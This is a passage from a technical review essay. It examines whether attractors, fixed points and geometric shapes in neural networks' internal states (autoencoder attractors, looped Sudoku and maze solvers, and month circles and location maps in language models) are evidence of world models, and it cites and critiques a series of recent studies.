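The experimental support is better. Fumero and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found the attractors for 2,000 of its training images. They then scored new images by the average distance from their paths to the nearest of these attractors. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ImageNet images, the method wrongly accepted 26 to 30 per cent of images from four other collections. A method based on distances to the features of training images wrongly accepted 34.5 to 100 per cent. A more refined comparison, which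 allows for the spread of the features, did nearly as well as the attractor method on photographs of plants and animals (31 per cent) but wrongly accepted more than 80 per cent of the images in two collections of scenes. So the paths carry information about which images the model trained on.

### Too much capacity or too much constraint

To see when attractors copy training images, Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders, with bottlenecks of 2 to 512 numbers, on three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, and photographs of objects and animals. They ran each network from training images until it settled, decoded the attractors, and measured how similar each was to the closest training image. Networks with bottlenecks of 2 to 16 had attractors that closely resembled training images, and they reconstructed unseen images poorly. As the bottlenecks got wider, the attractors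 resembled training images less and varied in more directions, and the error on unseen images fell.

It is odd that the smallest networks memorise most, because excess capacity also leads to memorisation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found memorisation in a network with far more capacity than its 500 photographs required. Fumero and colleagues found it too. With the bottleneck fixed at 128, their networks had attractors closer to the training images when there were fewer of those images. A network with excess capacity can fit every training example almost perfectly, with an output that changes little around each one. A very narrow bottleneck can't represent most of the differences between images, so the network fits even its training data badly and many images end up at the same few attractors.

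"Memorisation" may be the wrong word for the narrow networks, because the similarity measure can't distinguish a copy from a prototype. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two images treated as lists of pixel values, and it equals 1 if the images are identical apart from overall brightness. Suppose every image in a group is the sum of a shared average and an individual part half as large and at right angles to it. The average then has a similarity of 0.89 to every image in the group, although it copies none of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting a training image as recovered only if the result was within 10⁻⁷ of it.

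Changes during training raise the same doubt. Fumero and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a bottleneck of 128 on handwritten digits, and repeatedly computed its attractors from 5,000 training images, 5,000 test images and 5,000 samples of noise. At first every starting point led to the same attractor. The number of attractors then grew, and for training and test images it levelled off at about the same time as the test error. The attractors reached from noise took longer to catch up, but became increasingly similar to those reached from training images. Similarity to the training images was high in the first epochs (passes through the data) and fell as the network improved. But a network that sends 5,000 digits to one attractor, or to a few, isn't storing them individually, so the early attractors are more likely to be crude averages.

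Memorisation through excess capacity, by contrast, seems to come late in training. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) summarise work by Bonnaire and colleagues on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. These models began to produce good images after roughly the same amount of training whatever the number of training images. They began to memorise only later, and the training time this took grew in proportion to the number of images. Someone who finds attractors resembling the training data should therefore check the training error and the stage of training before interpreting the resemblance.

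### Attractors grown from noise

In their most ambitious experiment, Fumero and colleagues searched for attractors using random noise instead of images. They took the autoencoder that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to compress pictures, and ran its re-encoding map from 4,096 noise samples, one for each dimension of its latent space. They then tested whether the resulting attractors could be combined to represent real images. For 500 images from each of six datasets, an algorithm approximated each image's latent state with a weighted combination of a limited number of attractors. The datasets included everyday photographs, satellite pictures and microscope images of tissue.

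For comparison, Fumero and colleagues ran the same algorithm with 4,096 random directions at right angles to one another. The attractors gave a lower error on all six datasets, though the paper plots the errors as curves without giving exact numbers. They got a similar result with the autoencoder of a larger version of Stable Diffusion. They conclude that one can recover information stored in a network's weights without any input data.

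That much seems right, but random directions are easy to beat because they contain no information about images. If an algorithm picks the best 5 per cent of them, about 205, they capture only about 28 per cent of the squared length of any latent state. Almost any building blocks adapted to images should do better, including the simple wave patterns used in JPEG compression. Attractors of an untrained autoencoder, or noise passed once through the trained one, would make more informative comparisons. The second would show whether the attractors matter or whether the decoder and encoder impose the useful structure in a single pass.

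When decoded into images, the attractors show textures and geometric patterns that Fumero and colleagues say have no meaningful content. This also counts against the view that they hold rich knowledge of the world. Their success with both satellite pictures and tissue slides is consistent with this, because nearly all images contain edges and textures, while a model of streets or faces would be of little use for a microscope slide.

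Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has textures as attractors, but the separate network that generates the images has different ones. Sharma and Martiniani report that many of that network's most stable attractors are memorised training images, while its shallow ones are nearly featureless.

### A model of images or of the world?

Fumero and colleagues connect attractors to generalisation with an inequality that bounds the error on a new image by the sum of two terms. One term measures how badly the nearest attractor's picture matches the image, and the other measures how far away that attractor is in latent space. (The proof omits a factor of two, since the square of a sum can be up to twice the sum of the squares.) But the argument works for any set of points in the latent space, not only attractors, so it gives no reason to think that attractors are especially good prototypes.

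One direct test of whether a network has learned something general is to train a second network on different examples and compare the two. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two noise-removing networks on non-overlapping sets of images. With enough images, the networks learned nearly the same probability density and generated images that were distinct from the training images. One could apply the same test to attractors, which should largely agree between the two networks if they are prototypes but would differ if they are copies of training examples.

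Agreement between the networks would rule out copying, but it would not show that they model the world. Part of the agreement could come from their shared design. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks favour wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image, even when trained on images for which other patterns would work better. The rest could come from image statistics. Neighbouring pixels, for example, usually have similar colours.

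Images with high estimated density are also not necessarily realistic. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) steered diffusion models towards the images with the highest estimated density and got blank, blurry or cartoon-like pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. For a set of photographs of faces, the density estimates had a 97 per cent correlation with the amount of information in the image, with simpler images scoring higher. The densest point can be far from typical samples even in a simple distribution. If a state consists of 4,096 independent numbers from a standard bell curve, the densest point has every number equal to zero, yet nearly all samples lie about 64 units away from it. A map that always moves towards higher density may well end at a picture unlike anything in the data.

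A dataset with known causes, at least one of which isn't obvious from the pixels, would help to decide whether attractors hold general knowledge or stored examples. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (Weinmann and Klopotek, 2026) uses a dataset close to this, taken from the *Ising model*, a simple physical model of a magnet. Each image is a 16 by 16 grid of sites that point up or down, and neighbours tend to point the same way. A grid's magnetisation is the average direction of its sites, and its energy depends on how many neighbouring pairs point in opposite directions. At a given temperature, the energy alone determines how probable a grid is.

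Autoencoders were trained on 300,000 grids and, at several stages, their outputs were fed back in. In the run examined most closely, which had a bottleneck of eight numbers, all grids initially went to a single fixed point. After 681 training steps, they moved onto a line, where they were ordered by magnetisation. Later the paths spread out in a second direction as the network began to reproduce finer detail, and the ordering by magnetisation weakened. No separate direction for energy ever appeared, and distances in the latent space matched differences in energy well only while magnetisation was a good proxy for energy.

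The line is weak evidence that the network discovered something about magnets, because magnetisation is just the average brightness of the image. A weighted sum of the pixels gives it, so it fails Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be learned. Energy is a better test because no weighted sum of the sites can compute it. Reversing every site changes the sign of any such sum but leaves the energy the same. The network did worse on energy, producing grids with too few boundaries between up and down regions and therefore too little energy.

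The network may still contain usable information about energy, since Weinmann and Klopotek compared distances and did not train a probe for it. A fuller experiment would train one, change the latent state along the probe's direction, and check whether the decoded grid gained or lost boundaries as predicted. For photographs, the equivalent would use computer-generated scenes in which the researcher sets the position of the lamp and the shape of each object. If the attractors were organised by those settings, even for combinations missing from the training set, image statistics would be a much less plausible explanation.

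## Does settling at a fixed point mean that a model has found the right answer?

Puzzles make it easier to judge whether a network has settled on the right answer, because each has a solution that anyone can check. The most common test is Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles with one solution each. A network gets credit for a puzzle only if every cell is right.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

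In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters, and trained it on variations of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. An input network turns the puzzle into a list of numbers x, and a module F then updates a state z up to 16 times:

zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, x)

Each update is called a *segment*. An output network can turn the state into a completed grid after any segment, and a learned halting rule determines when to stop. HRM is a looped model, but it fills in a whole grid at once instead of predicting the next token.

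The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has an accuracy of 55.0 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme, according to Ren and Liu's *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026). It is named for two parts inside F, one of which updates more often than the other, but this hierarchy seems to matter less than the repetition. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a recurrent transformer without the hierarchy solved 51.4 per cent of 500 held-out puzzles at its best checkpoint.

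Training a network like this would normally mean tracing the effect of each weight through all 16 segments, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang and colleagues instead score the grid after every segment and trace the effect of the weights through that segment alone. They justify this shortcut by assuming that a correct solution is a fixed point, so that once the state gives the right grid, F leaves it unchanged. Differentiating z\* = F(z\*, x) with respect to the weights w gives

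dz\*/dw = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂w,

where I is the identity matrix, J is the Jacobian of F at the fixed point and ∂F/∂w is the effect of the weights within one segment. If J is small, (I − J)⁻¹ is close to the identity, and a single segment gives nearly the right result.

For example, the rule z′ = az + w has its fixed point at w/(1 − a). A small increase in w moves the fixed point by that increase times 1/(1 − a), but the shortcut always uses a factor of 1. The shortcut is accurate when a = 0.1, where the true factor is 1.11, but not when a = 0.9, where the true factor is 10. If the state never settles, the formula doesn't apply.

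### Failures on easy puzzles

The assumption seems to hold on Sudoku-Extreme itself. Once HRM solved a test puzzle, later segments did not change its answer. Ren and Liu then gave it puzzles missing only one row or one cell. HRM often found the right answer in the first few segments and then replaced it with a wrong one. It stayed stable on only about 75 per cent of these puzzles, and sometimes its answer to a grid with a single empty cell was wrong in every segment. Nothing in the design makes HRM copy the given digits, so it can overwrite those too.

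Someone who knows the rules of Sudoku can fill a single empty cell by checking which digit its row lacks. HRM had evidently not learned the rules in a form that worked on every grid, so any model of the rules it contained was, in Li and colleagues' terms, local.

Ren and Liu attribute the failures on simple puzzles to HRM's training. All the training puzzles were hard, and because the shortcut treats each segment separately, HRM was rarely trained on nearly complete grids. They added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with a random share of the hidden digits filled in. The failures on simple puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9 per cent. HRM's ability to solve hard puzzles had therefore not made correct grids stable in general, and it needed examples of easy puzzles to learn that stability.

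### Spurious fixed points

HRM's error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from one segment to the next. On a single hard puzzle, the error usually drops to a fairly low level and stays there for many segments. It then falls suddenly to zero on some puzzles but never reaches zero on others. The average looks gradual because the sudden drops come at different segments on different puzzles.

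Ren and Liu plotted the state's path in two dimensions and found four kinds of trajectory. On some puzzles, the state reaches the solution within a few segments. On others, it stays near a wrong answer for a long time before jumping to the right one. In some failures, the state wanders or oscillates without settling. In the rest, it converges to a *spurious fixed point*, a stable state that decodes to a wrong grid.

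They took one puzzle on which HRM lingered and started the model from many states on a plane through the right and wrong fixed points. Runs that started nearer the right one reached it in one or two segments, while those that started nearer the wrong one stayed there for many segments, and some never left.

Ren and Liu call both places attractors, but HRM adds no randomness between segments, so a state that eventually escapes can't have been in the basin of a true attractor. Slow points or saddles better explain the temporary delays. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives firmer evidence that wrong answers can be true attractors. It studies small networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudoku and gives computer-assisted proofs, for 51 selected cases, that changing the input removes an attracting fixed point with a wrong answer. The one-unit network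 with w = 2 similarly loses its negative attractor when its input exceeds 0.53. In ten of the Sudoku cases, the network ended up at a different wrong grid after the fixed point was removed.

To explain why wrong grids might be stable, Ren and Liu count rule conflicts. If n(d, u) is the number of times the digit d appears in a row, column or box u, the count is

E = Σ max(0, n(d, u) − 1),

summed over all digits and all rows, columns and boxes. For example, changing one cell of a correct grid from 5 to 3 puts a second 3 in its row, its column and its box, so E = 3. In the puzzle they examined closely, the wrong resting place was at a shallow local minimum of E. Along the straight line to the right one, E rose slightly before it fell to zero.

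Ren and Liu therefore interpret spurious fixed points as local optima of a measure like E, though they consider it premature to claim that HRM minimises such a measure. Their plot also shows only a flat slice through a space with hundreds of dimensions for each cell, so E might fall steadily in some direction outside the slice.

The conflict count also distinguishes true fixed points from false ones, because it is zero only for a legal grid. A complete test must check that the grid keeps the original clues too, since HRM can overwrite them. This test examines only the answer, so it would work equally well on a grid that a person had filled in. Most questions that people ask a model have no such check, and for those questions stability would be most useful as a sign of a right answer.

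### Is the model guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning, because it settles at the first fixed point it reaches. They therefore gave it more attempts at each puzzle. One method relabels the digits, for instance by exchanging every 3 and 7, to make nine equivalent versions of a puzzle. Another runs ten copies of the network saved at different stages of training. In both cases, the final answer is chosen by majority vote among the runs that halted.

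| Remedy | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles in training | 59.9% |
| Saved copies | 64.2% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| Saved copies and relabelled digits | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

The easier puzzles add 4.9 percentage points by themselves but 11.5 on top of the other two remedies.

"Guessing" understates HRM's ability. A puzzle with 55 empty cells has about 3 × 10⁵² possible fillings, and HRM finds the right one in a single run more than half the time. Reasoning can also produce sudden success. A person stuck on a hard Sudoku may finish it quickly after one key deduction. Retrying helps any solver whose mistakes vary between attempts, although Ren and Liu argue that retrying typically matters less for deliberate reasoning.

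The word better describes how HRM ends up in one basin instead of another. HRM can move quickly to a nearby fixed point, but it has no reliable way to detect when a fixed point is wrong and leave it. The effect of relabelling is the best evidence that it lacks a general model of the rules. Swapping the digits' labels doesn't change the logic of a Sudoku puzzle, so a solver that had learned the rules in general form would do equally well on every version. HRM's answers varied enough between versions that taking a vote among them added 18.2 points.

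### Training for the right attractors

If easier training puzzles can make right answers stable, other changes to training might make wrong answers unstable. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) began with a looped network of about 5 million parameters that resembles HRM. They started each training run from a random state and added a little noise at every update. The random starts train the network to reach the solution from many states, and the noise can keep it from settling too early at a wrong answer.

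With 16 updates, these changes raised accuracy from 84.8 to 86.4 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme and from 44.9 to 82.2 per cent on 30 × 30 mazes. With 64 updates, accuracy was 93.0 per cent on Sudoku and 88.9 per cent on mazes. With 128 runs per puzzle from different random starts, it was 99.8 per cent on Sudoku and 93.0 per cent on mazes.

Huang and colleagues chose among many runs by taking the one with the smallest *residual* (the distance between a state and its update) over the last few updates. In the original network, this method could do worse than a majority vote because some runs with small residuals had reached wrong answers. After the new training, it did at least as well as voting and often needed fewer runs.

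If F is a contraction, a small residual guarantees that the state is close to a fixed point, but the answer at that fixed point may still be wrong.

*Solve the Loop* describes Attractor Models, which use a numerical solver to find the fixed point directly instead of running the loop a set number of times. Training then adjusts the weights to improve the answer at that point. A version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and 93.1 per cent of a set of hard mazes, compared with 54.3 and 46.7 per cent for a version with 7 million. The main puzzle comparison lists only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the wrong answers were also fixed points.

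In a language model with 60 million parameters, the solver converged for 99.7 per cent of tokens. Yet the model's perplexity was 34, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Many of its top predictions were presumably wrong, and since nearly all of them converged, convergence can't be used to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

The network in *Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly updates a proposed solution instead of a hidden state. It turns random noise into a completed grid over many steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture, and at each step it also receives its own previous attempt. Such networks usually train only on attempts they made in a single step, but in use they receive attempts produced over many steps, which may contain different mistakes.

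With the usual training, the network solved 32.6 per cent of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Over many steps, its attempts changed less and less while the probability it gave to the correct digits fell, so it was settling on wrong answers with growing confidence. Helbling and colleagues then trained it on attempts produced by running it for several steps, a method they call *Fixed-Point Forcing*. With the same architecture, average accuracy over three training runs rose to 99.2 per cent.

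Helbling and colleagues also measured how well convergence predicted correctness, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was changing less than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.50 with the usual training, no better than chance, and 1.00 with Fixed-Point Forcing. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from the training. The perfect score may be based on few wrong answers, since an accuracy of 99.2 per cent leaves only about eight in a test of 1,000 puzzles. They also say that convergence is not a formal certificate of correctness.

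### Settled or not, right or wrong

A full comparison must include all four combinations of settled or unsettled and right or wrong. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, report these figures for the Equilibrium Reasoner. They ran it without noise for 1,024 updates on Sudoku and 512 on mazes, and counted a state as settled if each of the last 64 updates changed it by less than 5 per cent. The table gives their percentages as numbers per 1,000 puzzles.

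| | Right throughout the last 64 updates | Wrong or changing |
|---|---|---|
| State settled | Sudoku: 959; mazes: 840 | Sudoku: 0; mazes: 13 |
| State did not settle | Sudoku: 1; mazes: 24 | Sudoku: 40; mazes: 123 |

For this network, settling is strong evidence that the answer is right. On the mazes, 97 per cent of right answers came from settled states, compared with about 10 per cent of wrong answers, a likelihood ratio of roughly ten. On Sudoku, every settled state gave the right answer, to the precision of the published figures.

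Other networks can be right without settling. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped model that stops once its residual falls below a threshold. If the state oscillates, each update moves it only part of the way to its next value. This *damping* leaves the fixed points where they are but can make an unstable one stable. For example, the single unit with w = −2 has a slope of −2 at zero, so its state moves away from zero. If each update goes only halfway, the slope becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and zero becomes an attractor. So whether a state is an attractor depends partly on how the designer applies the updates.

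Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, tested the public version of this model on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. It solved 89 per cent, but none of the states it stopped at had a relative residual below 0.001, and the median was about 0.03. The model stopped because its state was changing slowly, even though it had not reached a fixed point.

Daulbaev and colleagues also built a model that must have a fixed point whatever its weights, even before training. Its state is a set of probabilities for the digits in each cell, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that any continuous map from the set of all such states into itself has at least one fixed point. (In one dimension, this means that an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.) The trained model solved 95.1 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme, but on a few other test puzzles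 it settled at a stable, wrong grid.

In Inui and colleagues' design, the state doesn't have to settle. The network averages its scores for each possible answer over all the updates so far. This average can become steady even if the state keeps going round a loop, just as a number that alternates between +0.96 and −0.96 averages to about zero. In one version they trained this way, about half the states never settled, although the share varied a lot between training runs. In more than 97 per cent of the unsettled cases, the network still gave the right answer throughout the last 64 updates.

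Averaging can also make wrong answers stable. Inui and colleagues applied it to the Equilibrium Reasoner and retrained only the output network. Among the Sudoku runs that had previously not settled, 79.7 per cent then gave a constant wrong answer and 3.4 per cent a constant right one.

How likely a stable answer is to be right also depends on the kind of problem. Inui and colleagues tested an older maze-solving network trained only on 9 × 9 mazes with one way out of the starting cell. It solved every test maze with one way out, including mazes much larger than 9 × 9. On mazes with two ways out, about 82 per cent of the answers that stayed constant between updates 4,900 and 5,000 were right, compared with only about 30 per cent on mazes with three. A constant answer shows that further updates are unlikely to change the output, but researchers have to check such answers on problems of the same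 kind to know how often they are right.

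## Can word statistics alone produce circles, timelines and maps?

A language model's states for month names can lie in a circle, and its states for city names can be laid out like a map. These shapes are representational geometry, not attractors, but people who find them are also likely to conclude that the network models the world. How strongly the shapes support that conclusion again depends on how often a system without a world model would show them.

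### Coordinates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, made the best-known case for the inference. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. For each name, they recorded the model's internal state at the last token and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or year of death, from it. On names left out of training, probes on the largest model reached an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) of 0.91 for coordinates and 0.84 for year of death. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

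They also raised a serious objection themselves. Suppose the model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction in its state space for each country. A probe could then learn the latitude and longitude of each country's centre and put every French town in the middle of France. The result would look much like a map, but the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

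To test whether the layout belongs to the model or comes from the probe, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the layout belongs to the model, because activation directions that represent regions larger than a country could produce the same result.

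Country labels don't help locate places within a single city, and the probes did much worse at that task. For places in New York, R² was 0.22 with the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.36 with the largest.

### From a table of counts to a circle

Writers mention January near February more often than near July. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what follows from this fact alone. They began with word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which give each word a single fixed list of numbers, its *vector*, and learn only from co-occurrence statistics. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. The methods in effect work from a table with the entries

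Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is zero if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two is close to the corresponding entry. The best vectors come from the table's *eigenvectors*, which are lists of numbers, one per word, that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues determine the visible shape.

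Now suppose the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them, counted around the year. Here is an invented example using every other month.

| | Jan | Mar | May | Jul | Sep | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mar | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| May | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Jul | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sep | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
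| Nov | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This makes the table *circulant*, so its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves that fit a whole number of times into the cycle.

The slowest cosine wave has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying January's row by these values and adding the products gives 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.4. March's row gives 0.7. Both results are 1.4 times the wave's value for that month, and the same holds for the other four months, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.4. The matching sine wave (0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87) is the same wave shifted three months later and has the same eigenvalue.

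If the cosine wave sets each month's horizontal position and the sine wave its vertical position, the months lie on a circle in calendar order. Another eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2.6, gives every month the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average. The other three are faster waves, each with an eigenvalue of 0.2. The circle therefore accounts for 82 per cent of the differences among the six vectors. The faster waves bend the circle out of the plane, and in real data they give it a saddle shape.

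The same calculation works for all twelve months. Real counts fit the assumption fairly well. In a table that Karkada and colleagues built from English Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months shrank roughly exponentially as the gap between the months grew.

### Years, states, chords and stars

Years do not wrap around, so their table is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, assuming the same exponential fall-off. The coordinates are again waves, but the range no longer holds a whole number of them. The years lie along an open, rippled curve.

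These waves explain why a linear probe, which can only add up coordinates with fixed weights, can read a date. The slowest wave rises over most of the range, which gives a rough date, and faster waves correct for its curvature. The probe's error shrinks as it uses more waves, and Karkada and colleagues derived how quickly it should shrink.

For places, they built a table for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between the states' centres. Its leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country. They found similar patterns in word vectors and in the internal states of two Google models, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's internal states for months and years also formed the predicted circle and rippled curve. They show the match mainly in plots. For the US states, they set aside Gemma's leading pattern because it reflected whether a state's name had two tokens.

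The theory covers fixed word vectors and doesn't explain what a language model does with context. The vector for "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, this distortion faded from layer to layer.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the argument to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026). One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. They replaced the real table of chord co-occurrences with one whose entries stay the same under transposition (moving all the chords up or down together) and inversion (a mirror reflection that exchanges major and minor). The simplified table accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the real one. For such a table, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords,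 in the order of the circle of fifths. The vectors computed from the real table matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

Their other new example is the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich had given seven language models unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is", for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear regression on the eight leading components of the state could predict a held-out object's position on the celestial sphere, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees in the best layers. For scale, the sky spans 180 degrees from horizon to horizon. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

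Storan and colleagues reanalysed the states of one of these models, Mistral Large 2. The similarity between two objects' states depended largely on the angle between the objects in the sky. The leading components of the states matched the objects' true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. Word vectors computed from four old star guides, totalling 131,000 words, gave a weaker version of the same sphere, with a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when shuffled.

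Storan and colleagues chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text, a tendency absent from a Wikipedia sample 130 times as long. So co-occurrence alone can produce a sphere if the text places neighboring objects near each other. The argument that Mistral's sphere came from such text depends on a simulation, in which 32 to 64 times as much of it would give a sphere as sharp as Mistral's.

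### Fixed word vectors as a baseline

If co-occurrence is enough to produce these shapes, fixed word vectors should pass many of the tests researchers have used on language models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on four published claims, about place, time, pain and emotion. For place and time, Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's stimuli, probes and train-test split, but replaced the model's states with fixed vectors.

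The simplest baseline represents a name by the average of its words' vectors from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. This can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also used *entity vectors*. These are fixed too, but each represents a Wikipedia article and is learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles linked with it. The table compares both baselines with two language models on the same test items. "Order within" is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's or century's average, so a probe that predicted only the country or century would score zero.

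| | GloVe, averaged | Entity vectors | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, R² | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Longitude, R² | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Median error in place | 3,480 km | 2,448 km | 1,192 km | 758 km |
| Order within countries (latitude) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Order within countries (longitude) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Year of death, R² | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
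| Median error in year | 175 | 109 | 124 | 84 |
| Order within centuries | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Entity vectors achieve about the same R² as Pythia for places and Llama 2 for dates, although no network processes the name. However, they have the advantage of already being matched to the right entity, whereas a language model has to determine which Paris a text means.

The high R² values also make the maps seem more detailed than they are. Putting every place at the average position of its country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, without ordering places within any country. Barenholtz replaced each of Llama 2's predictions with the model's average prediction for the place's actual country. This removed any order the model had within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Most of Llama 2's advantage over the averaged word vectors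 therefore comes from finding the right country or century, which is the kind of information word associations can provide. For example, the vectors for eastern places tend to be closer to words with British spellings, such as "organising" and "centred", while those for western places tend to be closer to the names of American universities.

For places, however, I think the low scores within countries somewhat understate what the language model encodes. A probe fitted to the whole world improves most by separating countries, so it may neglect finer detail. When Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama 2's states and trained a new probe on the remainder, the scores for order within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing everything that the GloVe vectors could predict lowered these scores only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 7B therefore encodes some local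 geography that the averaged word vectors don't. It is also a small model from 2023, and Barenholtz notes that larger models may encode more.

Leaving out a whole continent was a harder test than Gurnee and Tegmark's, which left out single countries, because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes it has hardly encountered. For every representation, including Llama 2's, the probe predicted the missing places less accurately than a constant guess at their average position would have. This is evidence against a single set of world coordinates that a linear probe could recover from any part of the map, but the model could still have separate regional maps.

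The other two claims concern inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in the states of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other controls. In their main set of 200 sentences, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen control 91 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Barenholtz got 85 to 88 per cent with averaged word vectors. That fell to 66 to 71 per cent when the controls were intense pleasant experiences, which all the language models distinguished from pain.

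Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude write stories that convey an emotion without naming it, so that a probe couldn't identify the emotion from its name alone. Those stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories, covering twelve emotions, that another model had written under the same instructions. Barenholtz could identify the emotion from averaged word vectors in 41 to 51 per cent of the test stories, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. A story that never uses the word "grief" can still contain related words such as "funeral".

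Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding can't distinguish world models or inner states from word associations, and does not conclude that language models lack such models or states. The comparison also doesn't apply to experiments that change a model's behaviour by altering its states.

### Are statistics and world models rivals?

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues leaves open the possibility that the circle of months has something to do with a model of the year, even if word statistics explain the circle. They took their table for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set the entries for all pairs of months to zero, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. They summarise this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the table, not the text. The vectors they computed from the edited table, with 1,000 numbers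 each, still put the months on a circle in the right order.

The months stayed in order because of the other words they appear with. "Ski" often appears near both December and January, while "beach" seldom does, so the two winter months get similar vectors even if the table contains no information about how often they appear together. A table with the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were used instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order.

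Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word has a season tᵢ in which it is most common, and at time t it appears with probability Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is high near the word's season and low far from it. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

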